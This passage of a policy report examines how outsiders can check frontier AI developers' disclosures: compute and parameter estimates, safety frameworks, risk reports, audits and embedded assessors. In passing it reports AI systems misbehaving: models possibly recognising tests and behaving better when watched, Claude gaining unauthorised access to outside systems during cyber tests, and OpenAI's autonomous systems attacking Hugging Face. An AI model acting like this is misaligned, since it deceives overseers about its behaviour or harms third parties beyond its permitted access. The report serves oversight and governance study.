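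When Epoch AI has little other information, it estimates a model's compute from its test scores, based on how much compute other models needed to do as well. *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP on this basis. These estimates assume a link between compute and capability, so Epoch AI warns that studies of that link should exclude them. The estimate will also be too high if a company has found an unusually efficient method, because its model will score as well as models that used more compute.

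Outsiders have more ways to estimate parameter counts. One is to work from the price and speed at which a company serves its model, since bigger models are slower and more expensive to run. Li instead asks the model obscure factual questions, such as the year in which a minor museum opened. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it must have stored them, and storing facts takes parameters. Li tested this with 1,400 questions on 93 models of known size, and the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size for 72 per cent of the models. A model that refuses to answer will look smaller than it is. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) infers a model's internal dimensions from its responses to large numbers of queries, but its tests covered models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

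| Withheld figure | Basis of the estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Epoch AI, with the main details published | Up to 3 times too high or low (90% range) |
| Training compute | Epoch AI, with some details ambiguous | Up to 10 times (90% range) |
| Training compute | Epoch AI, with the main details missing | Up to 31 times (90% range) |
| Parameters | Price and speed of the service | A factor of 2 or more |
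| Parameters | Li, from obscure facts | About 3 times too high or low (90% range) |
| Parameters | *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, smaller models only | 65% on average |
| Chips in use | Epoch AI, for OpenAI at the end of 2025 | 1.25 to 2.19 million, around an estimate of 1.74 million (90% range) |

Outsiders' estimates are most reliable for chips, because data centres, power supplies and financial filings are hard to hide, but the quality of these estimates still varies. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because Google does not make clear how many of its chips go to its AI laboratory.

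Estimates are least accurate for the training compute of secretive developers' models, the figure the law relies on most. If the best estimate for a model is 10^25 FLOP and the error is 31 times either way, the true figure could be anywhere from 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26, a thousandfold range with the European threshold in the middle. For DeepSeek-V3, two published numbers (37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens) were enough to estimate training compute to within about 30 per cent of what the hardware records imply.

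## What safety frameworks and accounts of decisions reveal

Figures for compute, parameters and chips help outsiders judge how capable a developer's models could be, but they don't show what the developer would do if it found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue that such decisions now matter to international security. AI's most important effects may come through the systems it changes rather than through objects that inspectors can count, and a laboratory's choice about whether and how to release a model can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. Developers' safety frameworks set out how they intend to make these choices.

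### The parts of a safety framework

The idea of safety frameworks came from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models and developers for severe risks, and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more later did the same. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the latest count, lists twelve companies that have published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. METR listed the threats each framework covers and looked for nine other elements.

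| Part of the framework | Kind of soft disclosure | Frameworks that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Threats the developer considers | Threat perception | 12 |
| Capability thresholds | Threat perception and doctrine | 9 |
| Commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | Doctrine | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | Doctrine | 9 |
| Security for model weights | Doctrine | 11 |
| Safeguards on released models | Doctrine | 12 |
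| Conditions for halting deployment | Doctrine | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | Doctrine | 8 |
| Oversight and accountability | Decision-making | 12 |
| Procedure for changing the policy | Decision-making | 12 |

A capability threshold describes an ability that would call for stronger safeguards if a model had it. It shows what the developer fears (threat perception) and when the developer promises to act (doctrine).

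The companies' frameworks list similar dangers. Eleven of the twelve name chemical or biological weapons. Cohere's does not, but its list includes malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. Six name AI that automates AI research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same companies' frameworks and found almost no commitment to look for dangers outside these lists. Nine companies scored zero on this point and none scored above 10 per cent.

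METR's counts show whether an element is present, not how strong it is. Every framework has something on accountability, but Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail, and that only OpenAI and Naver gave a board committee clear responsibility for AI risk. The counts also go out of date quickly. METR included Anthropic among the companies with halting conditions based on a version of its framework that Anthropic replaced two months later.

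### From test result to release decision at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* lists it as current. The policy has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: helping people with basic technical training make known types, and replacing the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers the automation of research, which Anthropic for now assesses only for research on AI.

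Anthropic crosses the research threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. For example, if training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined increase is 9-fold (3 × 3). Doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). This soft rule therefore depends on technical figures, including the rate at which algorithms improve, for which Epoch AI could only give a range of 2 to 50 times a year.

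Anthropic does not commit to particular tests. It writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers should instead make a strong argument for safety at each threshold.

The evidence goes into a risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In-house experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the marginal risk argument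 that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with an AI co-author, compares two documents that Anthropic dated one day apart in November 2026. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's safety testing, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the research threshold, but called this assessment "uncertain". The next day, in an amended prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic stated that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, because the rule covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect".

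Crossing this threshold does not block a release. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats. It also plans to fund ambitious security research, assess Claude's behaviour systematically, and attack its own safeguards more effectively than outside bug hunters can. Its recommendations for the whole industry go considerably further and include security that could keep out teams backed by leading states, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

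Anthropic firmly promises to delay in only two scenarios, both described in an appendix. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Elsewhere, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" a pause.

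A close reader of the policy can therefore say who will make a release decision and what information they will have, but can't predict the decision with much confidence. Even the consequences of the November announcement are unclear. A heavily redacted risk report on a model past the research threshold must go to an outside reviewer, but Anthropic based its determination on expected models and said it was still evaluating the implications.

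### OpenAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

OpenAI's rule for releases is firmer. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes, defines two levels of capability. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats, and "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI promises to reduce the associated risks "sufficiently" before it deploys a model at the High level, and applies the same requirement during development at the Critical level.

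At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence and recommends whether safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and may accept the remaining risk or act without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI has kept a plain condition for release, while Anthropic now asks for an argument, but executives at both companies judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

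Chinese companies have disclosed less. MiniMax, Zhipu AI and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments, but none had published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The nearest Chinese equivalent is a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, wrote with Concordia AI. The laboratory applied it in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), and Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the analysis to version 1.5 in February 2026.

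The Shanghai framework sets a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. The 2025 analysis covers seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion. OpenAI's list has three: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. All three organisations list biological and chemical threats and automated AI research. This is useful for governments to know, because it means American and Chinese experts already describe at least two dangers in similar terms. The Shanghai documents are less useful as doctrine, because a research institute can call a level of risk intolerable without committing MiniMax or Zhipu AI to holding a model back.

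### What a test score means

The meaning of a test score depends on choices the tester made. A reader who doesn't know those choices may misread the score, even though it looks like hard information, a number anyone can compare with a threshold.

One choice that safety frameworks reveal is the baseline for judging a model's risk. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely" make a threat possible, which could exclude help that people can already get elsewhere. A model could therefore count as dangerous under OpenAI's definition and harmless under Meta's, even if it gave the same answers to the same questions.

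Testers also choose how hard to try to get the best performance out of the model, which researchers call elicitation. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A low score on such a test may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Anthropic also conceded that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish a sixfold safety margin of scale mentioned in the original policy, because existing methods could not predict such a margin with confidence.

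The model itself can also distort test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score is a poor guide to how it will behave in use, even if the testers counted carefully.

As models improve, interpreting the results also takes more judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but added that this was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Scores are most informative when the developer also publishes the baseline, the prompting methods, the number of attempts and the computation allowed for each question, because another laboratory could then try to reproduce the result. A statement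 that a model scored below the threshold is much closer to opinion if it comes without those details.

### Frameworks, risk reports and safety cases

A framework describes what a developer would do, and a risk report describes how dangerous the developer now believes its models are. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system poses an acceptable risk. For biological weapons, a framework might require strong filters on any model that could help a novice. The risk report would describe how much the current model helps, how often people have got past the filters, and what the developer doesn't know. In the safety case, the developer would argue that the model's risk is acceptable. According to Stelling and colleagues, such arguments usually take one of three forms: the model is unable to cause the harm, other measures would prevent it, or the model is unlikely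 to attempt it.

*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues for publishing the evidence about risk rather than an argument that a system is safe. It proposes a report containing all the significant non-public evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risk, including incidents, broken commitments, employees' views of the danger and areas where the evidence is too thin to rule out a risk. The report would not need to state an overall level of risk.

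Redwood worries most about how safety cases affect the people who write them. A researcher asked to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons why it is. The company probably wouldn't stop if the argument failed, so the researcher would face pressure to produce a favourable one anyway. Redwood adds that shared evidence is more useful than one company's verdict because experts disagree widely about the risks. It also says that checking whether a company complied with its framework reveals little when the framework is weak.

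The best reply is that this no longer makes companies prove that their models are safe. Evidence about AI risk will often be sparse, and companies can hide damaging evidence or avoid looking for it. Readers could then take a risk report with no compelling evidence of danger as permission to continue. With a safety case, the same lack of evidence counts against the company, because it has not shown that its model is safe.

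Redwood accepts that developers should bear the burden of proof, but expects them to respond with poor safety cases. It also doubts that anyone would ever take strong action because "the safety case was weak". It suggests putting a safety case inside the risk report, where outsiders can criticise it, and asking developers to admit when they can no longer make a good one.

How to resolve this disagreement depends largely on whether anyone can stop the company from releasing a model. If a regulator can refuse a release, a failed safety case has consequences and the burden of proof is worth defending. If the developer decides for itself, a failed safety case changes little, and outsiders gain more from the evidence.

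Anthropic's August report mixes the two forms. On misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, the report follows the structure of a safety case, with eight numbered claims that build towards an overall assessment. Two of these claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that known misalignment would probably do little harm. The report then lists limitations and includes Claude's review of the assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) partly disagreed with the section on automated research. It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July.

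Redwood would ideally have an outside group write the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot of roughly this kind. METR assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part.

### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

The most important change to any framework so far concerns what a developer will do if its safeguards fall behind its models. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". But as Stelling and colleagues note, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own models would then add little to the overall risk. In that case it promised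 to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the commitment not to go ahead without adequate safeguards. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". Only conditional promises remain of the earlier commitment, in an appendix to the current policy.

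Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that one of the original goals was to create a "forcing function", in which a company would hurry to build better safeguards because it could not train its next model without them. The new policy is meant to get the same effect from a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its own progress on them.

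Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks how much the company had benefited from people who relied on the earlier promises. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Karnofsky's post recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The original documents described a policy that would change over time, so Anthropic had not promised never to revise it. But an employee who tells people to hold the company to a commitment invites them to treat it as more than a current plan.

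In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI judged that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment Anthropic would not follow. It welcomed the new risk reports and roadmap, though both rely largely on the company's own reporting. But it feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to strengthen its security and safety measures, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause and then paused anyway, so the wording of its policy was a poor guide to its conduct, even in a case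 where critics would welcome the difference.

### Whether developers keep to their frameworks

Anthropic's reversal supports a broader objection that these documents are vague and easy to write and revise. Stelling and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence for it. They scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, before its February rewrite, with a median of 18 per cent. Low scores are unsurprising in an industry this young. It is more telling that a company could score 54 per cent by adopting, for each criterion, the strongest commitment a competitor has already made in writing.

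Most companies write that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate". All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise found that many risk thresholds are implicit, so readers have to infer them from the company's planned responses.

Some revisions made the wording looser still. In February 2025 xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August it wrote that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 had defined dangerous automation of AI research partly as progress at about twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 replaced that figure with progress substantially faster than "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three decision-making councils with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues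 found no clear justification for these changes, whereas Anthropic published a long explanation of why it dropped the pause commitment.

G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 38 per cent on risk governance, compared with 12 per cent for Google DeepMind, 15 for Meta and 16 for xAI. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out.

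None of this shows whether developers follow their frameworks, since a developer may ignore a precise document or take more care than a vague one requires. The easiest promise to check is the one the companies made in Seoul to publish a framework. Eight of the twenty signatories had not kept it by November 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing suitable: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI on its devices.

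The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found AI companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR surveyed include security for model weights, which makes it one of the most common commitments, although the study suggests it was among the hardest to keep.

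Most of the remaining evidence is about Anthropic and comes from the company itself. Besides the weaknesses in elicitation and safety margins, its 2024 review disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some specified test tasks without first updating the policy. Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. The next version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic's reason, that rushing makes tests worse, is plausible. But the company responded to a missed deadline by relaxing it, and outsiders had no say in the decision.

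Anthropic has also kept promises that took real work. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It wrote one for Opus 4.6, even though it had decided that the model fell short of the threshold that would have required a similar analysis. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, almost three months ahead of its target. The company tested the system against the results of its bug bounty programmes, which is a fairly demanding comparison, although it did the grading itself.

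The examples in which Anthropic sacrificed the most are harder to connect to the framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin, who had objected to the loss of the pause commitment, among other things. Amodei pointed to strict filtering of biological content and a delay to the Mythos model, and Mowshowitz agreed that the company had given up a good deal by making such choices. But Amodei presented the later six-week delay as voluntary, so it can't show whether a company would obey a rule it wanted to break. The record of keeping promises to test, write and publish is therefore fairly good, at least at Anthropic, but there is little evidence about promises to stop.

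### A published rule as a standard

Even a weak framework gives outsiders a standard to hold a developer to. Without a public threshold, people debating whether Anthropic's research has sped up dangerously would have to argue about what "dangerously" means. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who compared Anthropic's published definition with METR's evidence on the company's rate of progress and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. A published rule may also acquire legal force, as in California, where a large developer can be fined for violating its own framework.

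Revisions become visible in the same way. Stelling and colleagues could not have shown that Google DeepMind had loosened its threshold if the earlier version had not contained a number. Anthropic keeps its old versions online with a log of changes, so anyone can see that it revised the research threshold in April and again in July 2026, before announcing in November that it had met the threshold. The July revision specified that a steady or slowing overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this difficult to define. Readers can compare the wordings and judge this explanation for themselves.

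The standard is useful only if outsiders learn when the developer has met it. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The determination appeared in the second amendment to the prospectus, which also omitted an earlier statement that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Someone who followed only the company's safety publications could have missed it.

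Companies that publish their standards also have an incentive to keep them vague. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's framework as the most detailed of twelve, and critics could quote the exact promise Anthropic had withdrawn. They would have no such promise to quote from a company that writes only that it "may" notify the police.

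## How outsiders can check each kind of disclosure

Training a large model takes chips, buildings and electricity, so outsiders can look for evidence of a training run even if the developer won't help. The evidence for a decision to release a model is in internal meetings, messages and documents, which outsiders see only if someone lets them in or speaks out. The common assumption that outsiders can check hard disclosures but have to take soft ones on trust became less true in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators in and the most exact methods of verifying compute were still proposals.

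### What nuclear inspectors found and missed

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the inspection systems behind three types of agreement: treaties to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, limits on the American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest system of each type had no known major failures. Baker found at most a few known attempts at serious violations, such as the development of a banned type of missile, and the systems detected all of them. This is encouraging but thin evidence, because there were so few attempts and undetected violations would not be in the record.

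Earlier nuclear inspections did worse. Governments that joined the non-proliferation treaties had to declare how much nuclear material they held and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measured the material, checked the layout of the buildings and installed surveillance. But the agency concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite the inspections. Governments then agreed to stronger rules that make it much easier for inspectors to investigate a suspicious site, though inspectors still depend partly on tips from national intelligence agencies.

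An AI inspector would also find it much easier to confirm that a declared data centre contains 50,000 chips than to confirm that its owner has no other data centre.

Baker applied this history to possible rules on training models with large numbers of specialised chips. He concluded that verification would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already managed, provided that engineers first developed affordable ways to check what a chip had done without exposing the user's data and software, and governments set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could expand later. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, and Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker roughly estimated that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be at or below what states already accept for nuclear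 non-proliferation, but he conceded that they might tolerate less for AI, which was a low security priority at the time.

### Evidence for a compute figure

Outsiders could use a chipmaker's sales records and a developer's inventory to calculate an upper limit on how much computation the developer can do. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proposed an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Inspectors could use it to check whether any chips a factory had made were missing from known data centres. For now, outsiders depend on company filings and on estimates such as Epoch AI's.

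An inventory would not show how anyone used the chips, and it would miss chips that a government made in secret. Aarne and Petrie accept that their system would miss small amounts of unregistered compute, because the most powerful models need far more. That concession is reasonable for pre-training but less so for fine-tuning, which needs very little compute.

Electricity use is harder to hide. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, notes that satellite images often show how a data centre gets its power, such as from on-site gas turbines or a connection to a nearby power station. Outsiders can already use these images, with data on power capacity, to confirm that a large site exists and estimate how many chips it could run. A record of the site's power consumption would also show when it was busy. Belfield argues that a one-gigawatt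 cluster makes economic sense only for training a frontier model, so it will become increasingly obvious where the largest training runs happen. But a satellite image can't show whether a cluster spent two months on one model or on twenty experiments.

An auditor could calculate a training run's compute from a data centre's logs, which can record which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. The auditor would add up the run's chip-hours and convert the total to compute, as anyone can with the GPU-hours that DeepSeek published. But the company keeps the logs, so the auditor also needs to know that they are complete.

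Anthropic had trouble with this when it searched a different kind of log. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The first count was therefore wrong, even though Anthropic was trying to disclose the incidents quickly. The company discovered the missing transcripts in August because it was assembling records that METR, an outside organisation, had asked for. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

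On-site inspectors could check the logs against the hardware by counting the chips and reading the electricity meters. If the logs showed that a cluster was idle in a month when it drew 70 megawatts, the inspectors would have reason to question them. No international body has the authority to carry out such inspections at AI data centres. Baker expected chip users to object that inspections could expose their secrets, but noted that states had accepted similar intrusions before. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

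The most ambitious idea is a chip that reports on its own use. In Aarne and Petrie's design, a secure second processor beside the AI chip produces verifiable statements about what the chip has done or will do. A government could then learn, for example, that a group of chips had stayed within an agreed limit, without seeing the model. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie described this as a proposed technology. Commercial security modules exist, but their makers did not design them to resist a hostile state.

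Rival governments would also have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that America's National Security Agency put subtle weaknesses into two encryption standards, and a chip could contain similar weaknesses. They suggest that each bloc could supply its own processor and that the device should lock if the two processors' results differ.

Factories would need checking too. One of several safeguards in the proposal is to test a random sample of finished devices thoroughly, perhaps one in a thousand. If *p* is the share of devices that inspectors test and *n* is the number that someone has tampered with, the chance of catching at least one is:

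1 − (1 − p)^n

Sampling one device in a thousand gives a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, a 95 per cent chance for 3,000, and a 0.1 per cent chance for a single device. Sampling is therefore good at exposing preparations for a large secret training run, which would take thousands of chips, but poor at preventing model theft, which Aarne and Petrie say might require compromising only one device.

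### Belfield's consistency test

Outsiders can check a developer's figures against each other before they inspect anything. Belfield proposes that companies share four facts before a large training run: its dates, the expected compute, a description of the data, and the model's expected capability. Scaling laws link these facts, so outsiders can have more confidence in each of them if all four are consistent, and can ask about any inconsistency they find.

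Suppose that an imaginary developer called Alder declares the following plan, along with the size of its cluster:

- **Dates:** 60 days of training on 50,000 chips.
- **Compute:** 8 × 10^24 FLOP.
- **Data:** 10 trillion tokens.
- **Expected capability:** about equal to a rival's newest model, which took 10^26 FLOP.

The compute and data figures are consistent with each other, since the usual formula applied to them implies a model of ordinary size, using about 133 billion parameters for each token.

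The dates do not fit the declared compute. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, roughly the speed DeepSeek's staff measured, 50,000 chips perform 2 × 10^19 operations per second, or about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP over 60 days. That is 13 times what Alder declared. At this speed the declared run would take less than five days. For it to last 60 days, the chips would have to run at about 3 per cent of their peak speed, when 30 to 50 per cent is normal.

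The capability forecast is suspicious, but much less so. Alder expects to match its rival with about a twelfth of the compute. It might have better methods, since Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varies between models by more than a factor of twelve, so this mismatch would prove little on its own. But a true figure of about 10^26 FLOP would explain both the dates and the forecast, and Alder has a motive to understate its compute, because the declared figure is just below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

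Innocent explanations are also possible. Alder may be running other jobs on the same cluster, or it may have left reinforcement learning out of its total. An auditor could check either explanation against the logs.

The test catches a dishonest developer only if the developer is careless. Alder could have declared a five-day run, and all its figures would have agreed. To detect that, outsiders would need at least one measurement that Alder did not supply, such as evidence that the site drew about 70 megawatts for two months, which is enough power for 50,000 H100 chips.

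Belfield applies the same method to model testing. Before training, the company would announce which internal and external teams will evaluate the model, what support they will get and how many weeks they will have. Afterwards, those teams can say publicly whether the company did what it announced. Outsiders can then check this part of a soft disclosure almost as easily as a date.

### Documents, interviews and whistleblowers

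Internal documents can establish what a company knew, what it decided and when. Interviews help outsiders understand the reasons and learn which documents to ask for. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it used existing internal material, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark the conclusions that depended on this private evidence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said of interviews in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), "They help you find your blind spots." But a company may choose whom outsiders can talk to, and employees may be reluctant to criticise their employer.

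Courts can require answers that a company would not otherwise give. OpenAI's published framework says that a board committee oversees safety decisions, but until recently outsiders had little idea whether it did anything. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, quotes testimony from a lawsuit involving Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Zico Kolter, who sits on the committee, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He also reported no pushback. The testimony is good evidence that the committee has some power, but it would be stronger if outsiders knew when and why the committee used that power.

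Whistleblowers can describe what documents leave out. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in 2026 and said that the industry was not nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying that the problem was more culture than specific rules. An outsider who compared the company's rules with its records could easily miss such a problem. But his account is one person's overall judgement, which is hard for others to verify.

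Specific allegations are easier to check. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described outside auditors negotiating with the company for small improvements in access, after Altman had publicly promised them employee-like access. The auditors would know if this was wrong. OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz worries that the dismissals, justified or not, will discourage other employees from being open with assessors.

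Even when a company cooperates, outsiders may not have enough time to examine the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit went to OpenAI to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site over three visits, and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. The investigators acknowledged that these agents had far worse judgement than human researchers, and one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. Outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026).

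### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators whose access to a developer is close to an employee's, so they can in principle see decisions as they happen. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects them to watch models during training, follow release decisions, talk to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator, whereas AI companies choose their own assessors.

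Altman and Dario Amodei both promised outside evaluators employee-like access in September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR and three other AI research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, as assessors. The two companies' terms of access are quite different.

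| Term | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | A separate, agreed topic for each assessor |
| Access | Six people with office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and records; no access to internal Slack messages |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed access |
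| Employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and can ask for others |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object in public | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Delay | NDTV's account of the terms mentions no waiting period | OpenAI can request delays |
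| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their own findings, but Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* give the details of Anthropic's terms. The arrangement's biggest advantage is its wide scope, which lets METR follow a problem from a test result to the people who decided what to do about it. At OpenAI, METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

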